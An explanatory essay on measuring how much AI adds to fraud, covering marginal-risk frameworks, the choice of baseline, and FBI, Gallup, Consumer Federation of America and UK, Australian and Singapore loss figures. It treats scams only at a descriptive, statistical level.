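# AI-enabled fraud as a test case for reasoning about misuse uplift

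## What misuse uplift means and why fraud is used to study it

Misuse uplift is the increase in a malicious actor's success, speed, scale or number of attempts that comes from having AI. In AI safety and policy, companies and governments use the term to judge whether a new model makes a crime or an attack easier than it already was. Most of the concern is about biological weapons and large cyberattacks, which are rare and planned in secret, so there is very little to measure. Fraud happens millions of times a year and leaves complaints, bank transfers and survey answers. The FBI reported $20.9 billion in internet crime losses for 2025, according to *AI Wrote the Perfect Scam and Now Fights It*, from the payments news site PYMNTS. People who want evidence about misuse therefore study fraud, though they draw quite different conclusions from it.

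### The terms, applied to one phone call

Suppose a scammer calls a woman using a computer-generated copy of her grandson's voice. She hears him crying and saying that he has had an accident and needs $3,000 today, so she sends the money.

The baseline is what the same offender could have done without the AI in question, using tools such as web search or hired labour. In a phone scam that clones a grandson's voice to deceive his grandmother, the baseline is an accomplice who sobs down a bad line and hopes she takes him for her grandson. Suppose 2 in 100 of the accomplice's calls lead to a payment, compared with 3 in 100 calls using the cloned voice. The uplift is one extra payment per 100 calls. Marginal risk is the risk that a technology adds beyond the baseline, so it depends on both the uplift and how many of these calls offenders make.

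Counterfactual impact is the difference between the harm that occurred and the harm that would have occurred without AI. If everyone who would have paid the accomplice also pays the clone, two out of every three people who pay the clone would have lost their money anyway, so AI accounts for one loss in three. The AI-involved share, meaning the fraction of frauds or losses in which someone reported or detected AI, includes all three. The two measures are easy to confuse. *Small models, big threats* (2026), for instance, reports that about a quarter of Americans have encountered an AI voice scam or know someone who has. That figure measures exposure and is compatible with almost any counterfactual impact, including a very small one.

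Researchers use "uplift" in different ways. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) ties harmful uplift to the advantage a determined user gains beyond what public documents, search engines and ordinary software provide. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids the word as a main label because it implies an improvement that the evidence does not always support. This objection has some merit for fraud. A cloned voice that sounds slightly wrong could make a grandmother more suspicious than a stranger's sobbing would, in which case the "uplift" would be negative.

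Percentages can also mislead. In the invented example, one extra payment per 100 calls is a 50% increase, which sounds alarming but may add very little fraud if few offenders make such calls. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating marginal risk in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in heart attack deaths is far worse than a 5% rise in shark attack deaths.

### Four kinds of fraud

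In investment fraud, the offender persuades the victim to put money into a worthless or nonexistent scheme, now often one involving cryptocurrency. The offender may spend weeks gaining the victim's trust and may show them false profits. AI can write and translate the messages, produce the website copy and generate video of a well-known person recommending the scheme.

In a romance fraud, the offender invents a partner, courts the victim online for weeks or months, and then asks for money or steers the victim towards a fake investment. Most of the work is conversation. Language models can write fluently in languages the offender does not speak and help one person keep up more conversations at once, and image models can generate photographs of someone who does not exist.

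Business email compromise is fraud in which a message that seems to come from an executive or supplier gets an organisation to pay the wrong account. AI can polish the message or imitate the executive's voice on a follow-up call. *AI-Driven Cybersecurity Threats* (2026) lists a 2019 case, the first to get wide press coverage, in which fake audio of a German chief executive cost a British energy subsidiary $243,000, and a 2020 case in which a clone of a director's voice persuaded a bank manager in the United Arab Emirates to authorise $35 million. But *Small models, big threats* describes how the networking company Ubiquiti lost over $46 million to impostors in 2015, before any of these tools existed. Three cases are too few to establish a rate, but they show that the baseline for this crime was already high.

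The running example is the family-distress call. In the usual version, the offender uses AI only to copy a voice, then makes a recording and sends it to the victim's relatives with a request for money. *Small models, big threats* also models the computing needs of a fully automated version, in which a language model composes the caller's replies in real time and a second model speaks them. The distinction matters for measurement because a copied voice might make each call more convincing, while an automated caller might mainly let one offender make more calls.

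### The marginal-risk framework

The usual method for reasoning about such cases in AI policy comes from *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024). The paper examined only the extra danger from open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and whose developers can neither monitor nor withdraw them. Opponents and defenders of open release were not addressing each other's arguments, and the paper proposed six steps, adapted from threat modelling in computer security, that a complete argument about misuse should contain. Applied to the cloned call, the steps are as follows.

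1. Identify the threat. The analyst names the crime, how the offender would carry it out, and who the offender is, since a lone amateur and an organised gang have different resources.
2. Describe the existing risk. Relatives lost money to impostors before voice cloning, and the analyst needs to know how much.
3. Describe the existing defences, such as bank checks on unusual transfers, warnings to the public, and the habit of ringing the grandson back.
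4. Look for evidence of marginal risk. Does the clone get past defences that stop the sobbing accomplice, or does it merely do the accomplice's job?
5. Ask how easily defenders could respond to whatever is new, including with AI of their own.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions, for example about how cheap and how good cloning will become.

Kapoor and colleagues then scored seven earlier studies, one for each of seven kinds of misuse, and judged six of them incomplete. Four are relevant here: Hazell's 2023 paper on spear phishing (deceptive messages tailored to one recipient); Ovadya and Whittlestone's 2019 paper, which covers voice cloning; the cyberattack part of a 2023 report by Seger and colleagues; and a 2023 study by Gopal and colleagues on pandemic agents.

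| Step | Spear phishing | Voice cloning | Cyberattack | Biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat | addressed | addressed | in part | addressed |
| Existing risk | in part | in part | absent | absent |
| Existing defences | absent | in part | in part | in part |
| Evidence of marginal risk | absent | in part | absent | absent |
| Ease of defence | in part | in part | in part | absent |
| Uncertainty and assumptions | absent | addressed | absent | absent |

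The voice-cloning paper scores highest of the four and the biology paper lowest. The scores rate the papers' arguments and don't directly measure danger, and Kapoor and colleagues warn that an incomplete study is not necessarily flawed. The phishing paper did not analyze whether AI-written messages get past the filters in email services and operating systems, which can catch a deceptive message whoever wrote it. Kapoor and colleagues objected that the biology paper never compared the model's help with what the internet already offers, and they pointed to two early trials in which language models gave no significant advantage over web access. Results of later biology trials have ranged from no evident uplift to a fourfold gain in novices' accuracy on computer-based tasks, according to *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026).

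They also worked two cases through all six steps. They judged the marginal risk of open models to be low for the automated discovery of software flaws, since attackers and defenders had used automated tools for years. They judged it considerable for sexual images of real people made without consent. The software judgement dates from February 2024 and rested on a stated assumption that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. Two years later, Sayash Kapoor was less sure of that. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, he and Arvind Narayanan acknowledged that AI might upset the balance again, with schools, hospitals and power grids at real risk. The method still works quite well after such a revision, because the assumption that might fail was already stated in step six.

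The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration adopted the paper's definition of marginal risk in *Societal Risks and Well-Being*, part of a government report on downloadable models. Later papers applied the idea beyond open-weight models and quantified it. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) first estimates the risk without language models, using historical rates and case histories, and then estimates how much the models add. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) does this for cyberattacks, with experts judging how a model's benchmark scores should shift each factor in the calculation. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) also separates existing risk from the risk AI adds, and uses this to propose common danger thresholds for AI companies. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum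 and colleagues, 2026) describes frameworks for anticipating misuse as immature.

AI companies use the idea of uplift in their safety policies, where the choice of baseline has caused trouble. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes four possible baselines: human performance, the state of the world at an earlier date, the company's previous model, and a competitor's model. Of the thirteen organisations that had published safety frameworks by October 2025, at least six referred to competitors' models as a baseline. In the case of the cloned call, a new voice model might add a good deal to what an offender could do with the tools of 2019, but next to nothing to what they could do with a rival's equally good model already on sale. The grandmother's loss is $3,000 whichever baseline is used.

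Critics fear that small increases in risk will add up. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* finds that developers are inconsistent about whether they compare a model with a world before modern AI or with the riskiest models already available, and warns that each model may look safe while the total risk becomes unacceptable. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls this a possible slippery slope. The blog post *Marginal Risk is BS* points out that if ten companies each raise the risk by 1% in a month, the total rises by about 10%, and that any company can shrink its own share by taking smaller steps. It also objects that other people's recklessness is not normally an excuse for endangering lives.

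These objections apply to using marginal risk to justify releasing models. Marginal risk remains largely sound as a way to measure AI's effect on a crime, as long as the analyst uses a fixed baseline and states its date. For fraud, the natural baseline is the period before offenders had generative models.

### Turning a slogan into a claim that evidence could refute

The claim that "AI supercharges scams" is hard to dispute because it is vague. *The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) separates three questions that this claim combines: whether the system can be used for a given crime at all (plausibility), how well it does the job compared with other methods (performance), and whether criminals in fact use it (observed use). A convincing demonstration of a cloned voice shows only plausibility. A trial can test performance. Police files and company investigations provide evidence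 of observed use, but offenders hide, so investigators see only the ones they catch.

A testable version of the slogan also has to specify an actor, a stage of the crime, a baseline, a unit and a date. One version might be that during 2026, gangs that already ran family-distress calls and adopted voice cloning got paid on a larger share of answered calls than they would have with a human imitator. Here the actor is an established gang, the stage is persuasion, the baseline is the human imitator and the unit is payments per answered call.

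Changing any one element can change the answer. Cloning may add little to the persuasiveness of an established gang that already has good actors, but may help a beginner with no accomplice much more. If the unit is total dollars lost, the claim could be true because more people took up the crime, even though no call became more convincing. Reports of real cases often omit some of these elements. The UK's AI Security Institute's *An evaluation framework for AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime* notes that offenders often conceal fraud deliberately, and that reports do not always specify which models offenders used or how well existing defences performed.

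### Breaking harm into factors

The unit matters so much because total harm is a product of several quantities:

harm = offenders × attempts per offender × success rate × loss per success

In an invented example of the family-distress call, 100 offenders each make 1,000 calls a year, 2% of the calls succeed, and each success brings in $3,000. That gives 2,000 payments and $6 million in losses. If AI doubles the calls to 2,000 per offender while the success rate halves to 1%, payments and losses stay the same. An observer who measured the crime by counting calls would report that it had doubled.

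The success rate could plausibly fall because the extra calls go to less promising people, or because families who have heard about cloned voices start to ring back and check. The factors affect one another, so a good estimate of one is not enough to estimate total losses. Suppose a trial finds that cloning raises the success rate from 2% to 3%. With everything else fixed, losses rise from $6 million to $9 million. But if cloned calls take longer to prepare and each offender makes a third fewer calls, losses stay at $6 million.

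The formula also separates AI-involved losses from counterfactual ones. Suppose the original rates hold, but easy tools draw in 20 new offenders, so that 120 people cause $7.2 million in losses. If AI voices are used in 60% of the payments, the AI-involved losses are $4.32 million. Losses without AI would have been $6 million, so the counterfactual impact is $1.2 million. A headline could attribute $4.32 million in losses to AI, even though AI increased losses by only $1.2 million.

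One weakness is that "loss per success" is an average, and a single successful business email compromise can cost tens of millions of dollars. A few large cases can therefore affect the total more than thousands of small ones, and the average will swing from year to year.

### Three ways of arguing from fraud

Some people find the fraud record reassuring. Criminals want money, have few scruples, and have had good language and voice models for several years, so if fraud has not surged, they argue, fears about harder kinds of misuse are probably overstated. The journalist Jamie Bartlett made the factual part of this argument in ITWeb Brainstorm's *AI cybercrime threat fails to materialise* (2025). Bartlett thought criminals, like most legitimate businesses, had seen AI's potential but were struggling to work out how to use it. Bartlett expected this to change within 12 to 18 months, a period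 that ended in October 2026.

The best-known case for slow change more broadly is the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, in which Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI's large economic effects will take decades. Their argument does not justify inferring from slow change in fraud that AI poses little biological risk. Their later essay says that the argument about slow adoption concerns the labour market, and that an attacker can cause harm without waiting for organisations to adopt AI. Their optimism about misuse depends on the balance between attackers and defenders, and on governments investing in resilience. The inference to biology would require showing that whatever held fraud back would also hold back a more dangerous offender, which a shortage of couriers to collect the money, for example, would not do.

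Others read fraud as an early sign of how quickly criminals take up a useful tool. The national security publication Lawfare has published the argument that deception of this kind is the greatest near-term AI threat in cybersecurity, because language models automate it well and technical defences struggle against it. Boston Consulting Group, in *How Agentic AI Will Industrialize Financial Scams*, expects AI agents to bring another step change in fraud, because online banking set off an explosion of it in some markets. BCG advises banks and so has some interest in that forecast, but the precedent is fair and shows that a new technology can raise fraud sharply. It doesn't show how much of the rise came from better deception and how much from money becoming easier to move. Of the two, only better deception is an obvious effect of language models. Kapoor and Narayanan cite and dispute the view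 of the journalist Derek Thompson, who accepts that AI is changing the labour market slowly but still expects it to become dangerous quickly across many domains.

Fraud may also be a poor analogy, at least for biological weapons, though the writers who give reasons to think so are discussing biology and make no claim about fraud. Abi Olvera, who interviewed biosecurity professionals for *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, argues that biological weapons are rare partly because they are bad weapons, since an attacker cannot aim or time them and a bomb or a gun serves almost any purpose better. AI makes the alternatives easier too, so it does little to change the choice. A fraudster, by contrast, can call another number the day after a failure and makes money from every success.

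A second difficulty is that changes in the probability of rare events are hard to detect. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, breaks biological risk into factors, from the number of capable people to deaths per epidemic, much as the formula above does for fraud. Righetti estimates that AI systems that passed certain thresholds of usefulness to a lone attacker could, without further safeguards, raise the yearly chance of an epidemic started by such a person from 0.15% to 1.0%, adding about 12,000 expected deaths a year. The chance of seeing no such epidemic in ten years would be about 98.5% at the lower rate and 90% at the higher one. A decade without an epidemic would therefore hardly distinguish the two rates, whereas a sevenfold rise in any common fraud would be obvious within a year.

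The analogy is closer for cyberattacks, because part of the crime is the same. The Lawfare article cites studies in which more than three-quarters of malicious cyber operations begin with tricks such as phishing and impersonation. A measured change in how often people fall for an AI-written message is therefore evidence about how those attacks begin as well as about fraud, but not about what an intruder can do once inside the network.

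## Counting the fraud that involves AI

To calculate the share of fraud that involves AI, an analyst needs a set of frauds, a rule for deciding which of them involved AI, and a choice between counting cases and counting dollars. Two large American sources for 2025 differ on all three, and their estimates range from about 2% to 12%.

### What the FBI's complaints contain

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) collects reports of online crime. The *2025 IC3 Annual Report* lists 1,008,597 complaints for that year, with reported losses of $20.877 billion. The FBI tagged 22,364 of the complaints (2.2%) as AI-related, and these account for $893 million (4.3%) of the losses. The average AI-related complaint reports a loss of about $40,000, roughly twice the average for all complaints.

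The shares vary a good deal by type of crime:

| Crime type | AI-related complaints | Share of complaints | AI-related losses | All losses | Share of losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 4,356 | 6.0% | $632 million | $8.65 billion | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | 135 | 0.5% | $30 million | $3.05 billion | 1.0% |
| Tech support | 574 | 1.2% | $19 million | $2.13 billion | 0.9% |
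| Confidence and romance | 626 | 2.7% | $19 million | $929 million | 2.0% |
| Employment | 691 | 2.8% | $13 million | $363 million | 3.5% |
| All complaints | 22,364 | 2.2% | $893 million | $20.88 billion | 4.3% |

Investment fraud makes up 71% of the AI-related losses. Outside it, AI-related complaints account for only 2.1% of the money.

Family-distress calls are a very small part of the total. In its section on AI, the FBI puts losses to these calls at just over $5 million, but it's not clear whether that covers only calls with a cloned voice. The FBI files them under confidence and romance fraud, with no separate row in its crime tables, so readers can't calculate from those tables what share involved cloning.

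The figures are also imprecise. Each complaint has one crime type, so the AI-related rows should add up to the total, but they come to only 13,496 complaints and $799 million. Some complaints presumably have no type, since the rows for all crimes also add up to less than their total. The FBI gives two figures for AI-related complaints that mention cryptocurrency, 7,623 and 8,712. A few large cases can also determine the AI-related share of losses in small categories. For example, just 63 AI-related complaints account for 38% of the losses from counterfeiting and copyright theft.

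### What Gallup's respondents reported

Most victims never complain to the FBI, so a survey can reach people whom IC3 misses. *United States of Scams* (2026), which Gallup produced with the Stop Scams Alliance, surveyed 5,173 US adults in January and February 2026. About 6% said a scammer had deceived them out of money in 2025, and another 4% said this had happened to someone else in their household. Of the 472 people who described a scam, 12% (fewer than 60) said it included AI or a deepfake, meaning a synthetic imitation of a real person. Gallup's margin of error for this group is 5.2 percentage points, so the figure could plausibly be from 7% to 17%.

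Gallup also estimated that scams cost American adults $68 billion in 2025. It multiplied the share of adults who had lost money themselves (5.8%) by the adult population (267 million) and the average loss ($4,371). A few very large losses dominate that average. More than half of the scams cost $500 or less, but some cost tens of thousands of dollars (Malek Ash, 2026, *Scam Victims Report Billions Lost and Harm to Mental Health*). The 95% confidence interval for the total is therefore wide, from $33 billion to $114 billion. Gallup asked only about the costliest scam in each household, which lowers the estimate somewhat.

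Only 13% of the scams reached the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, or federal law enforcement. Most victims told someone, usually their bank, but banks and payment apps don't generally pass these reports on to the national systems that police use. Victims also reported larger losses more often, taking 3% of scams under $125 to the federal authorities, 11% of those between $125 and $1,999, and 20% of those costing $2,000 or more. Federal complaint files therefore overrepresent expensive scams.

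### Why the two shares are not comparable

The FBI's 2.2% and Gallup's 12% measure different things. Gallup asked respondents whether the scam had involved AI. The FBI tags a complaint as involving AI only if the complaint mentions it, so if a victim suspected a cloned voice but didn't mention it, the FBI counts the complaint as a case without AI. This difference alone could explain much of the gap.

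The denominators also differ. The million complaints to IC3 include ransomware, data breaches, harassment and nearly 200,000 reports of phishing or spoofing, many of which cost the recipient nothing. Fewer than half, 452,868, were what the FBI calls cyber-enabled fraud. Gallup counted only scams in which a person lost money through deception, and left out most identity theft and card fraud. The FBI's complainants include businesses, while Gallup interviewed individuals about their households. The average loss per IC3 complaint was $20,699, while the median loss per scam in Gallup's survey was $500.

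Gallup's 12% is also a share of scams, not dollars. Multiplying it by $68 billion gives about $8 billion, but that assumes scams involving AI cost victims as much on average as other scams. In the FBI's data they cost about twice as much, though the FBI's complainants are an unusual group, and the ratio among all victims could be quite different.

### Errors in both directions

Victims can report only what they notice. An employee who pays a false invoice cannot tell from a well-written email whether a person or a language model wrote it. Only 135 of the 24,768 complaints about business email compromise refer to AI, but one would expect so few whether offenders hardly ever used AI or used it for nearly every message. Gallup cautions that victims may find AI hard to detect.

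Offenders know which tools they use, so researchers can ask people inside the trade. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) reports interviews with 145 insiders about romance scams, conducted partly to find out whether criminal groups already used language models. It also describes a seven-day test in which people who did not expect to be talking to a machine exchanged messages with one. A victim in that position has little reason to mention AI to the police. Interviews with insiders avoid that problem, but insiders can't easily supply the national total needed to calculate what share of fraud involves AI.

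The FBI compares the $632 million in AI-related investment losses with total investment losses of more than $8 billion, and concludes that many victims do not realise the extent to which AI may be involved. This may be true, but the gap is not evidence for it, because the same gap would appear if most investment fraud involved no AI.

Complaints can also mention AI when the offender did not use it. Appendix B of the FBI's report defines the "AI Related" tag as meaning that the information reported "contains a reference to artificial intelligence". The appendix describes such tags generally as relating to the tool used to commit the crime, but this definition requires only a mention of AI. Suppose a man puts his savings into a website advertising an "AI trading" program that earns 3% a day. The program doesn't exist, and the offender typed every message by hand. The man's complaint would still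 meet the definition because it refers to AI.

The published tables don't show how many complaints involve imaginary AI products used as bait. Investment fraud is the obvious place to expect such bait, and it accounts for most AI-related losses. Cryptocurrency is involved in at least 74% of AI-related losses, compared with 54% of all losses. This could be because offenders use AI heavily against cryptocurrency investors or because they sell those investors imaginary AI products, and it is probably both.

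Gallup's question has a similar weakness, because a respondent could reasonably say that a scam selling an AI product "included" AI. Publicity may also lead to false reports. For example, a grandmother who has read about voice cloning might mistake a scammer's sobbing accomplice for a clone.

### The $6.3 billion estimate

The Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, estimates the true cost of AI-enabled fraud in 2025 at $6.3 billion. The estimate is the FBI's figure of $893 million multiplied by 7.1, so it is not an independent measurement.

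The multiplier comes from the original March version of the Consumer Federation of America's *The Scam Economy* (2026). It is based on a 2017 survey by the US Bureau of Justice Statistics, in which 14% of financial fraud victims had reported the crime to the police. Dividing the FBI's loss figure by 0.14 multiplies it by about 7.1. The July update applied this multiplier to the FBI's 2025 figure of $893 million to get $6.3 billion. The estimate therefore contains no new information about AI beyond the FBI's figure.

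Multiplying by 7.1 can't change the AI-involved share either, because the group applied the same multiplier to total losses. That gave $148.2 billion, and $6.3 billion is 4.3% of it, the same share as before. The Consumer Federation of America's press release, *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026), describes AI-enabled fraud as having "added another $6.3 billion". But that money is already part of the $148.2 billion, because losses tagged as involving AI are also counted under the ordinary crime types.

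The multiplier is also uncertain. The 14% is a share of incidents, and the group openly assumes that it also applies to dollars. If people report large losses more often, as they did in Gallup's survey, 7.1 is too high for dollars. The group calls its choice conservative, but it also cites a 2025 Pew survey in which 26% of people who had lost money to an online scam or attack contacted the police. That rate would cut the AI figure to $3.4 billion. However, reports to the local police may not reach IC3. In Gallup's survey, victims reported only 7% of scams to federal law enforcement, a rate that would raise the AI figure to nearly $13 billion. All of these totals start from the same 22,364 complaints.

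Underreporting affects AI's share of losses only if victims of AI-enabled fraud report at a different rate from other victims. If they reported 10% of their losses, perhaps because being fooled by a machine embarrassed them, and other victims reported 14%, AI would account for 5.9% of all losses, compared with 4.3% of reported losses. If they reported a larger portion of their losses than other victims, AI's share of all losses would be below 4.3%.

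### Percentages from companies that sell detection

Identity-verification companies publish their own percentages. When someone opens an account, such a company typically asks for a photograph of a passport and a selfie, and its software looks for forgeries. If the company announces that some percentage of fraud attempts were deepfakes, it is counting only the attempts its software caught at its customers' sign-up pages. Many of those attempts failed, so nobody lost money, and one offender may have made thousands of them. The percentage could rise because the company signed up a cryptocurrency exchange or made its detector stricter, even if criminals were doing nothing different. The data exclude a grandmother who sends $3,000 to a scammer using a cloned voice, because she uses her own account and passes every identity check. The companies also sell protection against deepfakes, which gives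 them a reason to publicise the most alarming figure.

Growth rates are even harder to use, because they cannot be converted into a share without the starting number and the total number of scams. The survey paper *Risks & Benefits of LLMs & GenAI for Platform Integrity, Healthcare Diagnostics* (2025) lists a 456% increase in reports of AI-enabled scams between May 2023 and April 2024, from the blockchain analysis company TRM Labs, and a 31-fold rise in AI-generated email threats during 2023, from the security company Trend Micro. A 456% increase could mean that reports rose from 100 to 556, or from 10,000 to 55,600.

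### A lower and an upper bound

The two kinds of error can be combined in one formula:

AI-involved share = tagged share × (fraction of tags that are genuine) ÷ (fraction of genuine cases that carry a tag)

Losses tagged as involving AI make up 4.3% of reported losses. False mentions of AI make this figure too high as an estimate of AI's actual share, while unnoticed or unmentioned AI makes it too low.

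For the lower bound, suppose that every AI-related investment complaint concerned an imaginary AI product, that all the other tags are genuine, and that no victim failed to notice the use of AI. Removing the $632 million in investment losses leaves $261 million, or 1.3% of reported losses. This is almost certainly too low, because the FBI describes investment scams that use AI-generated videos of celebrities and chief executives, but it shows that the $893 million is not a minimum. SecureWorld's *FBI: AI-Enabled Fraud Topped $893M in 2025* (2026), an article on a cybersecurity news site, calls that sum "a floor, not a ceiling". This is only half right, since victims leave many losses unreported but some of those they report may not involve AI.

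The upper bound assumes that every tag is genuine and requires a guess at how many genuine cases are tagged. Gallup's 12% is about five times the FBI's 2.2%, and the estimate assumes that the whole gap comes from victims who would have mentioned AI if asked. If half of the victims of AI-enabled fraud don't notice the AI even when asked, the tags would catch about one case in ten, and AI-involved losses would be $8.9 billion.

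| Case | Assumptions | AI-involved losses | Share of reported losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower bound | All investment tags are false; victims miss nothing | $261 million | 1.3% |
| As tagged | False tags and missed cases cancel out | $893 million | 4.3% |
| Upper bound | All tags are genuine; tags catch one case in ten | $8.9 billion | 43% |

The upper bound is much weaker than the lower one. It takes a ratio from two sources that are not comparable, applies a case-based ratio to dollar amounts, and relies on a guess about how many victims notice. If only one victim in five noticed, the same calculation would put the share at 107%, so those assumptions can't all be true.

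The FBI could tighten the lower bound with fairly little effort by reading a random sample of the 4,356 investment complaints and recording whether the offender used AI as a tool or offered it as the product. The upper bound depends on frauds in which the victim didn't notice the use of AI, so better complaint forms would help only a little. Tightening it would take evidence of what offenders did, such as seized computers, insiders' accounts or the records of the companies whose models they used.

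## Estimating how much fraud would have happened without AI

The fraud-industry blog Frank on Fraud (2025) describes a scammer who uses ChatGPT to keep up 30 online romances at once. All 30 victims count towards the AI-involved share, but if she could have managed 20 romances by hand, AI accounts for only 10 of them. The blog also reports a study in which every scammer interviewed used AI in daily work, but this does not show how much they would have stolen without it.

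Nobody can observe 2025 without AI, so an analyst has to use a substitute, which could be the same country in earlier years, countries with different rules, or kinds of fraud that AI helps less.

### The American trend

The FBI's figures for reported losses run as follows.

| Year | Reported losses | Growth on previous year | Increase in dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $4.2 billion | | |
| 2021 | $6.9 billion | 64% | $2.7 billion |
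| 2022 | $10.3 billion | 49% | $3.4 billion |
| 2023 | $12.5 billion | 21% | $2.2 billion |
| 2024 | $16.6 billion | 33% | $4.1 billion |
| 2025 | $20.9 billion | 26% | $4.3 billion |

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, so nearly all the growth of 2021 and 2022 came before chatbots were widely available. Losses grew by an average of 57% a year over those two years and 27% a year over the next three.

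That makes it hard to argue that chatbots set off the rise in fraud. They could still have had a large effect, because growth might have slowed much more without them. The pandemic years were unusual, and British fraud losses also peaked in 2021, according to the *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), which UK Finance, the trade body for British banks, compiles from its members' records. In dollars, the two largest American increases came in 2024 and 2025.

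The estimated effect of AI on fraud losses, and even whether it is positive or negative, depends on how the analyst extends the earlier trend. If losses had kept growing by 57% a year after 2022, they would have reached about $40 billion in 2025, and AI would appear to have prevented $19 billion of fraud. If they had kept rising by the average dollar increase of 2021 and 2022, about $3.05 billion a year, they would have reached $19.5 billion, which leaves $1.4 billion that AI might explain. Losses grew by roughly 30% a year between 2015, when they were about $1 billion, and 2020. Growth at that rate from 2022 would have brought them to about $23 billion in 2025, more than victims reported.

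Losses reported to the FBI grew between 2020 and 2025 mainly because the average loss per complaint rose, from about $5,300 to $20,699. The number of complaints rose only 27%, from 791,790 to 1,008,597. If AI had mainly let offenders reach many more people, we would expect a larger rise in complaints, unless most of the additional attempts failed. AI may have increased the average loss by helping offenders sustain long conversations, but the spread of fake cryptocurrency investments, which can take a victim's life savings, also increased it.

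### Countries with the same tools and different rules

Offenders who targeted Britain, Australia and Singapore had the same AI tools as those who targeted Americans, but banks, telephone companies and online platforms in those three countries worked under different rules. The British column below covers authorised payments, in which an offender tricked the victim into sending the money. The Australian figures come from the National Anti-Scam Centre's *Targeting scams* (2026), which combines reports to five organisations. The 2024 and 2025 figures for Singapore come from the Singapore Police Force's *Annual Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2025*.

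| Year | UK | Australia | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | £583 million | A$1.8 billion | |
| 2022 | £485 million | A$3.1 billion | |
| 2023 | £460 million | A$2.7 billion | S$652 million |
| 2024 | £484 million | A$2.0 billion | S$1,112 million |
| 2025 | £576 million | A$2.2 billion | S$913 million |

Between 2022 and 2025, reported losses doubled in the United States, rose 19% in Britain and fell 30% in Australia. Singapore's losses reached a record S$1.1 billion in 2024, then fell in 2025 and again in the first half of 2026, to S$410.6 million, according to Bernama's *Singapore Scam, Cybercrime Cases Fall 17.9 Pct In H1* (2026). They are still far above their earlier level. Chua (2025), in *Scam victims in Singapore lose record $1.1 billion in 2024*, puts the total since 2019 at more than S$3.4 billion, which implies an average of only about S$400 million a year from 2019 to 2022.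 In Ireland, payment fraud rose 27% to €179 million in 2025, according to the Central Bank of Ireland's *Payment fraud increases by 27% to reach €179 million in 2025* (2026), although the number of fraudulent transactions barely changed.

The comparison shows that losses don't have to rise as AI improves. But it can't measure how much fraud AI added, because AI reached all of these countries at about the same time. If AI raised fraud by 10% everywhere, subtracting one country's growth from another's would cancel that 10% and leave only the effect of local conditions. No rich country has internet banking but no chatbots, so there is no proper control.

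Evidence that the rules themselves made the difference is suggestive at best. Australian telephone companies reported blocking 492.7 million scam calls and 153.5 million scam texts in 2025, and reports of scams that began with a phone call were 74% below their 2021 level. But Australian losses fell most steeply in 2024, before parliament passed the Scams Prevention Framework in February 2025, and the government had still not designated the industries the framework would cover when the centre published its report in March 2026. Britain has made banks refund most victims of authorised fraud since October 2024, and losses rose 19% in the following year. The Singapore Police Force's *Scams and Cybercrime Fell by Almost a Quarter in 2025* (2026) credits the force's anti-scam measures and public education, which is plausible, but one would expect the police to credit their own work.

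The number of fraud attempts can also change without a matching change in losses. BioCatch, which sells fraud detection to banks, says in a foreword to UK Finance's report that scam attempts at nine British institutions rose 62% in 2025. Confirmed cases of authorised fraud rose only 7%. If those institutions are typical, the proportion of attempts that succeeded fell by about a third. AI could have produced many of the new attempts while adding little to the losses.

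### Types of fraud and languages

Comparing types of fraud within one country avoids differences in law between countries. If AI matters a great deal, frauds that depend on fluent writing or on imitating someone should grow faster than other frauds.

The types of fraud that AI might be expected to help most, those that rely on impersonation or long conversations, mostly haven't grown faster than other fraud. Total reported losses in America rose 67% between 2023 and 2025, while losses to business email compromise rose just 3% and losses to confidence and romance fraud rose 42%. In Britain, losses to CEO fraud, in which the offender poses as a company's boss, fell 53% in 2025 to £5.6 million, though there were only 197 cases, so a few large ones could move the figure either way. Romance scams grew 25% there between 2022 and 2025, while purchase scams, in which a seller advertises goods that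 don't exist and then disappears, grew 76% despite needing far less conversation. In Singapore, Malay Mail (2026) reports significant falls in losses to business email compromise and to "fake friend" calls, which are similar to family-distress calls.

Investment fraud is the main exception. It grew 89% in the United States from 2023 to 2025 and accounted for nearly half of the increase in total losses. In Britain it nearly doubled between 2022 and 2025. AI is useful for this crime. Some of the growth may be romance fraud recorded as investment fraud, since offenders often meet investment victims on dating apps.

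UK Finance offers a better explanation than AI for much of the pattern. Invoice fraud, CEO fraud and impersonation all divert a payment that the victim meant for someone genuine. Banks can catch some of these by checking whether the name on the account matches the name the customer typed. The check does little when the victim trusts a fake investment firm and means to pay it. Defences therefore improved most against the frauds in which imitation matters, so AI could have had an effect there that doesn't show up in the losses.

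Fraud by people posing as officials has moved in opposite directions in different countries. American complaints about government impersonation rose from 14,190 in 2023 to 32,424 in 2025. The Online Citizen's *Scam cases in Singapore fall 27.6 per cent in first recorded decrease* (2026) reports that such cases rose 123.6% in one year in Singapore. British losses to people posing as police or bank staff fell to £55.5 million, the lowest since 2020. The categories aren't identical, but local conditions seem to matter more here than AI, which was available in all three countries.

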